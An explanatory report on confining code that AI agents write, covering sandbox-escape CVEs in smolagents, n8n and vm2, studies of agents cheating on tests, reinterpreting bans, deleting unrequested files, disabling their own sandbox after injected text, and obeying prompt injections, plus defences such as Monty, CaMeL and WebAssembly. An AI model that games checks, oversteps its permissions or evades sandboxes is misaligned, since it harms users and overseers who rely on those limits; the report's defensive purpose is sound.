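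The number of CVEs also depends on how many people look for flaws and what happens to their reports. The *huggingface / smolagents* page on huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws, lists 23 reports dated May to July 2025. Only one led to a CVE (CVE-2025-5120) and a $250 payment. Ten others have the status "informative", five "not applicable", three "duplicate" and three "spam", and one reporter closed their own report.

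One of the "informative" reports is about sandbox escapes in version 1.13.0, so the CVE count leaves out at least one report of an escape. Two of the three duplicates concern escapes from the evaluator. This weakly suggests that different people were finding the same holes, although they may have been looking in the same places.

A flaw in the remote executor, the option that Hugging Face recommends for untrusted code, might have stayed off the public record for procedural reasons if its finder had been less persistent. The flaw involved pickle, a data format that can run code when a program loads it. Zero Day Initiative (2025), an organisation that collects and publishes reports of flaws, reported it to a bug-bounty programme on 9 December. The programme rejected the report the next day as out of scope, and Hugging Face closed the case as a duplicate. Zero Day Initiative published the flaw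 anyway on 18 December, and it now appears among GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package*.

The records that cover exploitation mention no real attacks through these holes:

- For the Pyodide flaw in n8n, Trovato (2026), in *Technical Advisory*, found no reports of active exploitation as of 8 January 2026.
- For the n8n flaw of June 2026, the entry for exploitation in Arawa's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) is "none". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) shows that the flaw was not in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.
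- For the second smolagents flaw, Exploit Intel also has "none".
- For the incomplete fix in smolagents, GCVE (2026) has "poc", short for proof of concept, which means that someone has published a demonstration.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. Some of these entries were written within days of publication, and perhaps nobody checked again. An escape on a company's own server might also leave no trace visible to outsiders. But if attackers had been using these holes widely, at least one of the records would probably mention it.

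### A shared component and an off switch

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *DEF CON 34* on research from the hacker conference of that name. Flaws in the Pyodide sandbox affected seven products and could expose sensitive resources on their hosts. Companies that build on a shared component don't have to write their own guard, and more people are likely to examine the shared one, but one mistake can make all their products vulnerable at once.

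smolagents had offered a Pyodide option too. The reference page for version 1.25.0 credited it with strong isolation, and the page for version 1.26.0, which came out before the conference, no longer lists it.

The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) described the September case, a flaw in software from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The software's sandbox limited which files an agent could use, but the agent could turn it off without anyone's approval. An attacker only had to supply text that led the model to do so. The attack didn't depend on Python's internals. DeepSeek fixed the flaw in version 0.1.2-alpha.2.

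## Can a model simply be told what its code may not do?

The guards and checks described so far deal with code that a model has already written. A developer can also put the rules in the model's instructions beforehand, such as "Import only `csv` and `statistics`, read only `sales.csv`, and don't use the network." This takes one sentence and no engineering, and a good model will usually comply. Whether that is enough depends on how often the model fails to comply and why.

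### What an instruction does to the code

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in its input, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness. The developer's instruction is part of that input, so it can make a network request much less likely to appear in the program. But if the model writes one anyway, the instruction doesn't stop it from running, because the interpreter never receives the instruction.

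An import filter blocks a network module every time, whatever led the model to import it. But the filter doesn't check what a program is for, so it would block one that fetches an exchange rate the user asked for and allow one that replaces every sales figure with zero, if the program has permission to write to that file. The instruction "don't change the original figures" covers the second case, and a model can apply it to programs the developer never imagined.

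### One break in 1,000 runs

Suppose a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes 1,000 runs without breaking the rule is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one break is about 63%. The chance of at least one break is about 10% over 100 runs and above 99% over 5,000. To reduce it to 1% over 1,000 runs, the developer would need a model that breaks the rule about once in 100,000 runs.

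Assuming that breaks are independent is too optimistic because their rate can change. Clustering isn't the problem, since at the same average rate it would lower the chance of seeing any break at all.

Prompt injection can make a model break its instructions more often than its average rate suggests, because an outsider chooses the input. An average of one break in 1,000 may come from a few inputs that nearly always cause a break and a great many that never do. Ordinary users rarely hit on those few, but an attacker searches for them and can reuse any that work.

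Pressure to finish a task also changes how often agents break the rules. An agent that gets an error message tries something else, so a task it can't complete within the rules gives it many chances to break them. If agents share their work, one violation can lead to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

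Such copying can matter even if it is much rarer than that. Suppose 1,000 agents work one after another, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the rule unprompted, and each agent after the first break has a 10% chance of copying it. Copying leaves the chance of at least one break at 63%, but raises the average number of breaks from 1 to about 37.

### How well coding agents keep written rules

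Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether instructions keep agents from using files that contain the answers. They added a folder called `admin`, containing the solution and the tests, to each of 89 programming tasks. Monitors recorded every access to those files. Five agents, each with a different model, attempted every task under five conditions. One condition had no added instruction, and the other four had increasingly specific ones, from a general warning to a ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which two of the models used the files.

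| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| A warning to avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| A ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The four models other than Gemini used the files less and less as the instructions became more specific, so instructions clearly have an effect. One short sentence cut GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the files from a third of runs to none. But 88 runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs.

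Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but doesn't know which loophole it will find. A specific ban, like a deny-list, works only against the danger its author had in mind. But instructions can cover more than a deny-list can, since the general warning roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate without mentioning the folder.

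The wording of instructions can have gaps too. Under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran two scripts from the folder and then reasoned that the ban covered reading the files, not running them. Claude Opus 5, which had been warned about a possible leak, looked up the reference solution's "method" and treated that as different from looking up the answer. Outside an experiment, the developer could leave the folder out of the agent's container, which would have stopped all five models.

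Evidence from real projects is more mixed. Many developers now keep standing instructions in a file that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of such files with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 projects. They used model-written scripts to check whether the changes followed each instruction. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others practically never.

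Most of these rules are conventions about building and writing code. Voria and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 14.5% of such files dealt with security, so these results are weak evidence of how often agents would obey a ban on network access. Still, if a rule is one that agents never follow, they will almost certainly break it on the first run where it applies, and the developer may not know which kind of rule they have written.

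*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several rounds of requests, also found that agents complied less with rules in later rounds. The drop was much smaller for rules in a project's policy file than for rules in the user's messages. Agents were worse at following a changed rule than a new one, probably because the old version was still in the conversation. A developer who tightens a restriction halfway through a session may therefore get less compliance than they expect.

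*ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model breaks a written rule. In an omission, the model doesn't attend to the rule while writing, and in an override, it puts finishing the task or following the conventions of the surrounding code ahead of the rule. Repeating the rule might help with an omission but seems less likely to help with an override. The paper's system translates written rules into executable checks and reports violations to the agent. This helps enforce a rule, but only the part of it that a check can express.

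Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* that better prompting would not cure the overstepping they observed. In 24% of runs on their file-management tasks, smolagents running GPT-5 deleted files it had not been asked to delete. They combined guidelines with purpose-built tools, which cut misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents. Guidelines are themselves instructions, so this result can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. The models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

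### When an outsider writes instructions too

In a prompt injection, the developer's rule and the outsider's text reach the model through the same input, and both affect what it writes next. Studies report very different success rates for these attacks.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) offers some reassurance. It collected 43 real prompt-injection attempts from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and replayed them against five current models. The attacks failed against four of the models, but about one in five succeeded against the fifth, a small, fast model. Small models are the natural choice for an agent that has to process every incoming message. Some of the attacks failed because the model returned no answer, which also left its work undone.

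*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports much worse results. The harmful text was in the project's own files, and the user made an ordinary request to set up the project or run its tests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the user worded the request plainly.

| Agent and model | Preparing the project | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
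| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

When running tests, GPT-5.4 followed the planted text more than four times as often in one agent as in another. A model's resistance to such text therefore depends partly on the software around it, and a developer can't judge it from a score for the model alone.

Resistance to attack doesn't carry over well between kinds of work either. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in web-browsing tasks. Changing the system prompt showed that this resistance came from the models' training, not from the developer's instructions. But the same models gave in to as many as 100% of attacks on a coding benchmark, where the attack text came through skills, which are add-on instructions for agents. Saban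 concludes that developers have hardened models mainly for the browser, where attackers have tried most.

A large public competition found nearly the opposite ordering. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded in 2.51% of chats in coding scenarios, less often than in the other two kinds of scenario. But that figure counts every chat, including clumsy first tries, and an attack could fail just because it showed up in the agent's reply. Saban's 100% is the worst case, which matters more to someone defending a product because an attacker can repeat whatever works. Even at 2.51%, 40 independent tries would give an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success.

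In the GitHub study, many of the attacks were in comments that a web page doesn't display but a model still reads. A filter that removed such comments before the text reached the model ended compliance entirely, but it also removed every legitimate hidden instruction because it couldn't tell the two apart.

### What cheating rates say about coding restrictions

A model can also break a rule with no outsider involved, because doing so helps it finish its task. The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато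 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent runs is 55%. This estimate applies to tasks like Gray Swan's, where cheating is presumably more likely than in a task like averaging a column of sales figures.

Cheating and breaking a coding restriction only partly overlap. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only crossing a boundary closely resembles importing a forbidden module. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its program has cheated, but it hasn't used any file or network that a restriction would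 block.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a closer definition. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside a task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the task's rules. The tasks involved breaking into simulated computer systems within set limits. Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so those breaks were clearly not omissions.

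A model's cheating rate on one test doesn't reliably carry over to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other cheating tests. On one, all four cheated in 78 to 100% of impossible tasks, and on the other, they cheated in at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the test with the planted folder but least often on the impossible tasks. A developer who wants to know how often a model will ignore "no network access" has to test that rule.

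Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated one possible cause. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even where its developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this looks identical to doing what the developers want, so the researchers had to separate the two.

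Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

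A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over this run, whether the model kept the promise came to depend much more on which grader its documents described.

An instruction resembles such a promise, so if the finding holds more widely, instructions will be weakest where training never checked whether the model obeyed them. Whether it does is far from certain, because the study tested intermediate versions of an old model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they used.

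### What instructions are good for

Some rules can only be given to a model as instructions. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The task required permission to delete files, so a filter that blocked deletion would have blocked the task. The developer could have written "ask before you delete anything another team may need", a rule that requires judgment about people and their work.

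A one-line ban also adds only a few tokens to each request, and it needs no container, guard or upkeep when Python changes. The effect of longer instruction files on running time and cost is less certain. Voria and colleagues review one earlier study in which instruction files were associated with a 28.6% shorter running time, and another in which they raised costs by about 20%.

Instructions probably help most by preventing accidents, since a reminder is often enough to avoid them. A model that has a list of the permitted modules should also write fewer programs that the filter rejects.

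### Would better models make enforcement unnecessary?

Some results suggest improvement. In the attacks through project files, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 in the same agent. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. Later in 2026, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests differ, but these results suggest that a developer working on the problem can reduce it within months.

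However, AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more than raw ability. A more capable model that does break a rule may do more damage and be harder to catch.

If a new model breaks a rule a tenth as often but the developer runs it ten times as much, the expected number of breaks stays the same. A very low rate is also hard to confirm, because supporting a claim of one break in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 clean runs, under conditions that include real attacks. The developer would need a way to detect the breaks too, and AISI found that models don't reliably admit to cheating when asked. So even a developer who hopes to rely on the model needs monitoring outside it to find out whether that is safe.

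How much this matters depends on how much harm a break could do. One break in 1,000 is tolerable if the worst result is a badly formatted table, but not if the program could send a company's passwords to a stranger.

Munin, the research assistant described in *MuninAI*, runs all Python in a sandbox, whatever the task, instead of letting the model decide which programs need one. *MuninAI* argues that asking the model would put a random judgment into a system that people need to be able to audit, and that the model would have an incentive to give the answer "that costs it least". The randomness is reason enough, since the same request might run inside the sandbox one day and outside it the next. Prompt injection is another reason, because an outsider who can influence the program can also influence the decision about how to run it.

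Munin's designers also tried to manage how many tools the model used by changing its prompt. One change encouraged more thorough research and raised the median number of tool calls per question from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy. The effect of another reversed within two runs. They then added a counter to the program that runs the model, with a limit of 30 calls, and the highest number fell from 43 to 31. The first prompt was a poor test of obedience, since it asked for more thoroughness and the model complied. Still, the designers now put every limit on the model's behaviour into code.

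## Can a language be made safe from inside?

rexec, pysandbox and RestrictedPython all tried to take things away from a language whose designers had never meant to hide them. People who favour in-language restrictions can fairly object that this record counts against Python, not against the idea. A designer who starts with nothing, and adds only what safe programs need, has a much easier job.

A new language doesn't need types that list their base classes and subclasses, or stack frames that programs can read. Its author can write the interpreter in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and can check every operation against the same rules. A trusted function could still misuse its own rights on an attacker's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The object-capability model, which Tav borrowed for safelite, addresses much of this problem.

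### One readable file

Here are two ways to start a function that averages a column of sales figures:

```python
def average_by_name(path):
    file = open(path)    # uses the rights of the whole process
    ...

def average_of(file):
    ...                  # receives a file that is already open
```

The first function gets a file's name and opens the file itself, so it needs access to `open`, which will open any other file just as readily. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that code has merely because of the process it runs in. In ordinary Python the second function has just as much of it, since it can call `open` too. In a capability language it would work like this:

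1. The function starts with no access to anything outside itself. There is no global `open`, and no import that leads to one.
2. The host opens `sales.csv`, makes a small object whose only operation is to read the next line, and passes that object to the function.
3. The function can't forge a reference to another file. It can write the text "payroll.csv", but no operation turns text into a file.
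4. It can get further references only by creating new objects or by receiving them from objects it already holds. The reading object returns nothing but text, so the function never gets beyond this one file.

A reviewer can therefore work out the worst case from the line that calls the function. The function can still do harm by returning a wrong average, copying the file's contents into its result, or running forever.

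Passing an object instead of a name would also have protected Tymshare's billing file. If the compiler had accepted only an open file for its debugging output, the user who named the billing file would have needed permission to open it, and the compiler's own permission would not have mattered.

### Cannon's plan for Python

Brett Cannon tried to give CPython these properties as part of his doctoral dissertation. He wanted Firefox to run Python in place of JavaScript on web pages. In June 2006, he told Python's developers that he had taken a first design to four colleagues, including van Rossum, and that everyone seemed to think it was sound. He hoped to get it into Python 2.6.

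That first design hid some things and put checks on others. Code has to import a module before using it, so the interpreter can refuse the import. But code can use built-in functions without importing them, and Cannon thought this had made rexec fail. He wanted a permission check every time code used one of those functions, so that a file object that leaked to untrusted code would still be safe.

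His fuller plan, in Python's code archive, relied on capabilities instead. A restricted interpreter would start almost empty, and the host would give it files and other resources through proxies written in C. The proxies could check a program's arguments but would never need to ask who was calling. The plan would have removed or moved a good deal:

- the ability to create files and code objects directly from their types
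- the function that lists the types derived from another type
- bytecode files, because malicious bytecode can crash the interpreter
- modules written in C or built into the interpreter, unless the host allowed them
- the file paths recorded in modules and code objects
- the parts of the `sys` module that expose settings of the whole process

By June 2007 Cannon had changed the dangerous types and built the basic controls on imports. In *Secured CPython interpreter in embedded situations*, posted as Brett C. (2007), he said that nobody had reported a hole to him and that he would try to get the changes into the main version of Python if they held up. Few people had probably attacked the code, since the only outside test he mentioned came from someone who had compiled it and seen it fail immediately.

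The changes never reached the main version of Python, probably for reasons visible in the plan. Changes to built-in types would have applied to every Python interpreter, restricted or not, even though most programmers didn't need the feature. Programmers who used it would have lost most C libraries by default. Somebody would also have had to check every later change to Python against the plan, an objection van Rossum had already raised to rexec.

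The plan also assumed that Python source code could not crash a bare interpreter. CPython's developers don't guarantee this, and they knowingly leave some crashing bugs unfixed. Cannon's proposal to rewrite the import system in Python did survive, and his rewrite became the standard one in Python 3.3.

### Starlark

Google created Starlark for build files, which tell its tool Bazel how to assemble a program. It looks like Python, with functions, lists, dictionaries and `for` loops, but it has no classes, exceptions or `while` loops, and by default functions can't call themselves. The language has no operation for reading a file, the network or the clock. Once a module has loaded, its values can't change, so programs that share it can't interfere with each other.

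These omissions also guarantee that every standard Starlark program ends, which no checker can determine for every program in full Python. The host still has to set a time limit, because a few nested loops can run for years.

Starlark could average the sales column if the host read the file and passed in the rows, but it couldn't load pandas or even Python's own `statistics` module. The interpreter alone enforces these limits, and its main implementations are written in Java, Go and Rust, which prevent most memory errors.

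A Starlark build file can't run a command while the interpreter is evaluating it, but it can tell Bazel to run one later, because a build tool has to run compilers. Anyone who builds a stranger's project therefore runs the stranger's commands, even if Starlark works perfectly. An attacker who can already have Bazel run commands has little reason to look for an escape from the language, so a record with few reported escapes is only weak evidence that Starlark is secure.

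### Monty

Pydantic wrote Monty, an interpreter for model-written code, from scratch in Rust. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, code in Monty can't touch the host "because the interpreter implements no such operation". The clock and the source of random numbers are exceptions, and the host can replace both.

When a program calls `open`, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the request to separate code on the host, which determines how to handle it. The host can put `sales.csv` alone in a directory and give the program read-only access to that directory, which comes close to the capability model's single readable file.

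Similarly, the program can use none of a host object's attributes or methods until the host lists them. If a permitted method returns another host object, the call fails unless the host has chosen a policy for that object too. Code in Monty can therefore get from one host object to another only by a route the host deliberately set up. Most Python guards broke because code could get from a permitted object to a forbidden one by a route nobody had thought of.

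Pydantic's *Limitations* lists the features Monty leaves out, including generators, function attributes and the `compile` function. Attackers had used generators to reach stack frames in RestrictedPython, and `compile` to read files in pysandbox. Monty does have `eval` and `exec`, which most Python guards have to ban. They are much less of a problem in Monty because the code they run is under the same limits as the program that calls them.

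The ten-line sales average uses only features and modules that Monty supports, although Monty implements only part of `csv` and `statistics`. A version that uses pandas would fail, because Monty doesn't run third-party packages.

In spring 2026 Pydantic invited the public to steal a secret from a server running Monty. Someone did so in less than 48 hours and won $5,000. According to Pydantic, the attacker used a memory error caused by two mistakes in the interpreter, not a forgotten route between Python objects. To let programs change linked objects quickly, the interpreter's developers had written a few sections of "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. Those sections relied on the garbage collector, which frees the memory of unused objects, never to free an object still in use, but sometimes it did.

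Either mistake alone would probably have caused only a crash or a wrong result. Together they let the attacker run their own code outside the language, where the operations missing from Monty's Python no longer limited them. Pydantic fixed the flaw and tightened the server's file system, where a second person had found a weakness that didn't expose the secret.

Pydantic is reassured that nearly 1.5 million requests led to only one way out. But these requests came from about 650 network addresses, which is probably a better guide to how many people tried. The second round, which began at the end of May, is more encouraging. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped. A third round followed in August with a bounty of up to $20,000, and Pydantic now runs a continuous bounty programme.

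Over the same summer, Monty stopped relying on the language alone. Prefect, which co-sponsored the second bounty and used Monty in its product, had pointed out in Pydantic's announcement that "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." Monty's core library can still run inside the application's process, but the Python and native JavaScript versions now run each local session in a separate worker process. A WebAssembly build for JavaScript uses a worker thread instead.

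The worker process starts with no environment variables, so it never holds the application's passwords, but it is otherwise an ordinary process with no container or system-call filter around it. An attacker who took over a worker could also see later users' sessions until Monty replaced it, which happens after 1,000 uses by default. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, a release page for the core library, still calls the project "not ready for prime time", although several companies use it in production.

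### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the sales average to the address in the project notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program in a subset of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

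Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's policy. If an outsider has changed the address in the notes, the new address still has the notes' label. The interpreter can then block sales figures from being sent there or ask the user first, depending on the policy.

CaMeL can also distinguish a number the user supplied from one in a report, which a syntax check can't do. The model that writes the program never reads the report, so it can't have copied a number from there. If the program takes a number from the report when it runs, CaMeL labels the number with its source.

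The program can reach the outside world only through the tools the developer supplies, and it can't import arbitrary libraries. This makes the system somewhat less capable. CaMeL's designers report that it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. An injection can still make the second model extract a false address or write a misleading summary, because the labels limit what the program may do with that text but don't ensure that it is true.

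CaMeL's interpreter is research code that runs on top of CPython, and its designers warn that it probably has bugs. Such bugs matter less for prompt injection than they did in smolagents, because the model that writes the program hasn't been given any text written by outsiders. If that model broke the rules without outside influence, the interpreter would be a safeguard much like those that failed in earlier products.

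### Python compiled to WebAssembly

Starlark, Monty and CaMeL restrict the language, while WebAssembly leaves Python nearly whole and restricts the machine it runs on. A WebAssembly program gets its own block of memory and can't address anything outside it. To reach anything else, it has to call functions the host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open one. As in a capability language, the program has no ambient authority and can't forge references, but these limits apply to the program as a whole, not to the objects inside it.

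CPython compiled this way still has its stack frames, its revealing types and the bugs in its C code. An attacker who exploits them controls an interpreter that can reach almost nothing. It usually can't start processes or open ordinary network connections. Libraries written in C need a special build. Pyodide, the best-known version, includes such builds of pandas and NumPy, so it can run the sales average code as a model would probably write it.

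The trusted code is now the WebAssembly runtime, which translates the program for the real processor. Runtimes have flaws too, and in March 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used one, fixed a compiler error that could let a program read and write outside its own memory. WebAssembly also takes longer to start than Monty. Pydantic measured 16 milliseconds for Wasmtime and 2,700 for Pyodide running in Deno, a JavaScript runtime. A Docker container starts much more slowly than Wasmtime but much faster than Pyodide in Deno.

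Pyodide's worst failures have come from the bridge to its host. Its developers built it for browsers, where a Python program has good reason to call the web page's JavaScript and the browser confines both. On a server, JavaScript may have all the rights of the process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a critical flaw in mcp-run-python, a tool that ran Python in Pyodide and left this bridge open. Any Python code could change the JavaScript environment around it and take over the server. n8n's Pyodide flaw also concerned the separation between Pyodide and its host, and in both cases the bridge gave Python code access that WebAssembly alone would have blocked.

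A small interpreter can have the same problem. SCI runs programs in the language Clojure and gives them only the functions and classes that the host chooses, with no access to files by default. But when SCI runs on JavaScript, its text and lists are the host's own JavaScript objects, and a few of its standard functions can read any property of such an object. If a program can get from a piece of text back to the host, withholding file access doesn't help much. Borkent, who designed SCI partly for sandboxing, withdrew his recommendation to use it that way on JavaScript in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*.

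Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, February 2026) describes getting Monty to run inside WebAssembly. An attacker who exploited a memory error in Monty would still be confined to WebAssembly's block of memory, and would need a second flaw, or a careless bridge, to get out.

### Why Java gave up its Security Manager

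Java is the strongest evidence against the idea that Python's only mistake was to add safety late. It had memory safety and private attributes from the start, and the Security Manager from version 1.0. At that time its standard library had only eight packages, and the security rule was simple. Programs from the web could not use files or the network freely, while programs already on the machine could.

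The library then grew quickly, and in version 1.2 Java's developers replaced the simple rule with individual permissions for every piece of code. By 2021, according to OpenJDK, Java had dozens of permissions and hundreds of checks, and developers had to consider the Security Manager whenever they added a feature.

The Security Manager was also very hard to use. A developer who wanted a program to read files from only one directory couldn't just grant that permission, because the Security Manager would then block every other sensitive operation, such as writing a file. There was no way to permit everything except reading other files, so the developer had to find out what the program and all its libraries did. Many developers granted every permission instead. The checks were also slow, so Java left them off by default.

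Few applications ever used Java's Security Manager, and the web programs it was made for disappeared. It also gave no protection against 19 of the 25 kinds of software flaw that a 2020 industry list ranked as most dangerous. Java 24 permanently disabled it in 2025. OpenJDK's proposal for the change cites the Security Manager's low use and the work of maintaining it. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a later release will remove the rest of its programming interface. OpenJDK now points people to containers and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) instead.

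The Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code that had led up to a request, whereas a capability system gives a function only the one file it needs, so the Security Manager's problems don't show that capabilities can't work. But a growing library would be a problem for either design, since someone has to decide what each new feature may access.

### vm2, abandoned and revived

vm2 is a library for running untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript on servers. Like pysandbox, it restricts a full language from within the same process. It places proxies between the untrusted code and the host's objects, and tries to control every exchange between them.

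The maintainers of vm2 gave up in July 2023, after nine years. A researcher had reported an escape that vm2's *Discontinued* described as "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". The maintainer who had done most of the recent repairs said he couldn't fix it without changing the whole strategy. When a user asked why such holes had appeared only after years of work, he answered that Node.js sometimes intervened where vm2 had been designed as if only the JavaScript engine would act, and that nobody on the project had looked into those cases.

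The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* (2026) dates the project's revival to late 2025. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported the first critical escape since then, which the maintainers patched in January 2026. Eleven more vulnerabilities followed about four months later. The "impossible" flaw did get a fix, but its check was too narrow and someone soon found a way around it.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists at least 45 advisories for 2026. Some concern crashes, time limits or leaked information rather than escapes. At least eight describe a way round an earlier fix or protection. Four apply only to recent versions of Node.js, which had added or changed a feature that vm2's guards didn't cover. At least eight others apply only if the host has allowed the program a particular module, such as one for encryption or secure connections. On 27 September, OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence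 service, described another critical flaw, in the rules for loading outside modules.

vm2 is maintained again, and its maintainers fix reported problems, but they no longer present it as enough protection for running strangers' code. On the vm2 project page, they warn that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. They consider vm2 suitable for plug-ins by vetted authors, combined with other protections, where the host needs fast access to shared objects.

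### When a limit inside the language holds

The limits that have lasted best combine a small language, few bridges to the host and a small body of trusted code. Each condition matters for a separate reason, and a design can meet one while failing another. SCI was small, but its values were the host's own objects. A mistake in a few lines of unsafe Rust defeated Monty's protection, even though it had few bridges to the host.

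The number of bridges is the easiest of these for a developer to control. If 20 independent checks each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%, compared with 13% for 200 checks. One person can also examine all 20. What each bridge does also matters, because a host function that fetches any web address gives the program network access even if the language itself has none.

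Small languages also tend to grow. Java started with eight packages. Pydantic says Monty's compatibility with CPython improved massively between May and August 2026, and that some modules are missing only because they haven't been implemented yet. Starlark has faced less pressure to grow because build files need few features, but people will ask a general assistant to use pandas. Of the designs that start small, only WebAssembly can run pandas today, by confining the whole interpreter instead of trying to make Python safe.

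## What does isolation from outside do that a guard inside cannot?

An operating system can confine an ordinary Python process much as WebAssembly confines a specially built one. Stinner recommended this after pysandbox failed, and Hugging Face and n8n now give similar advice. The operating system enforces the limit whenever the process requests something outside itself, so the limit doesn't depend on what the code did inside the interpreter.

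### One request for a private file

Suppose the program that averages Alice's sales figures also tries to read `passwords.txt`, a file in her home folder. On Linux this normally takes five steps:

1. The program calls `open` with the file's name, and the interpreter finds the built-in function.
2. CPython's C code checks the arguments and calls the C library, a standard collection of low-level functions.
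3. The C library makes a system call named `openat`. It gives the kernel the call's number, the memory address of the file's name, and a number that means "for reading".
4. The kernel finds the file and compares its permissions with the process's user ID. The process is running as Alice, so the kernel allows the request.
5. The kernel returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which the process uses in later system calls to read the contents.

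A guard inside the interpreter acts at steps 1 and 2, for example by replacing `open`. Code can avoid the replacement by getting the original function from a stack frame, and code that exploits a memory error may bypass both Python and the C library. Either way, the code still needs the kernel to open the file, because a process can't read the disk by itself. An outside boundary adds a check to the kernel's own or hides the file from the process, so the request fails whichever route the code took. The program gets an ordinary error such as "permission denied" or "no such file".

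Introspection therefore no longer helps the code affect anything outside the process. In the six-object example, the code may well reach object 6, the real `open`, but calling it no longer opens the file.

Code can still use introspection to reach data already inside the process. It needs no system call to read a password the host left in the interpreter's memory or an environment variable the process received when it started. A file the host opened before the limit took effect usually stays readable too. So the host has to start a fresh process and give it only what the task needs, as n8n does in external mode.

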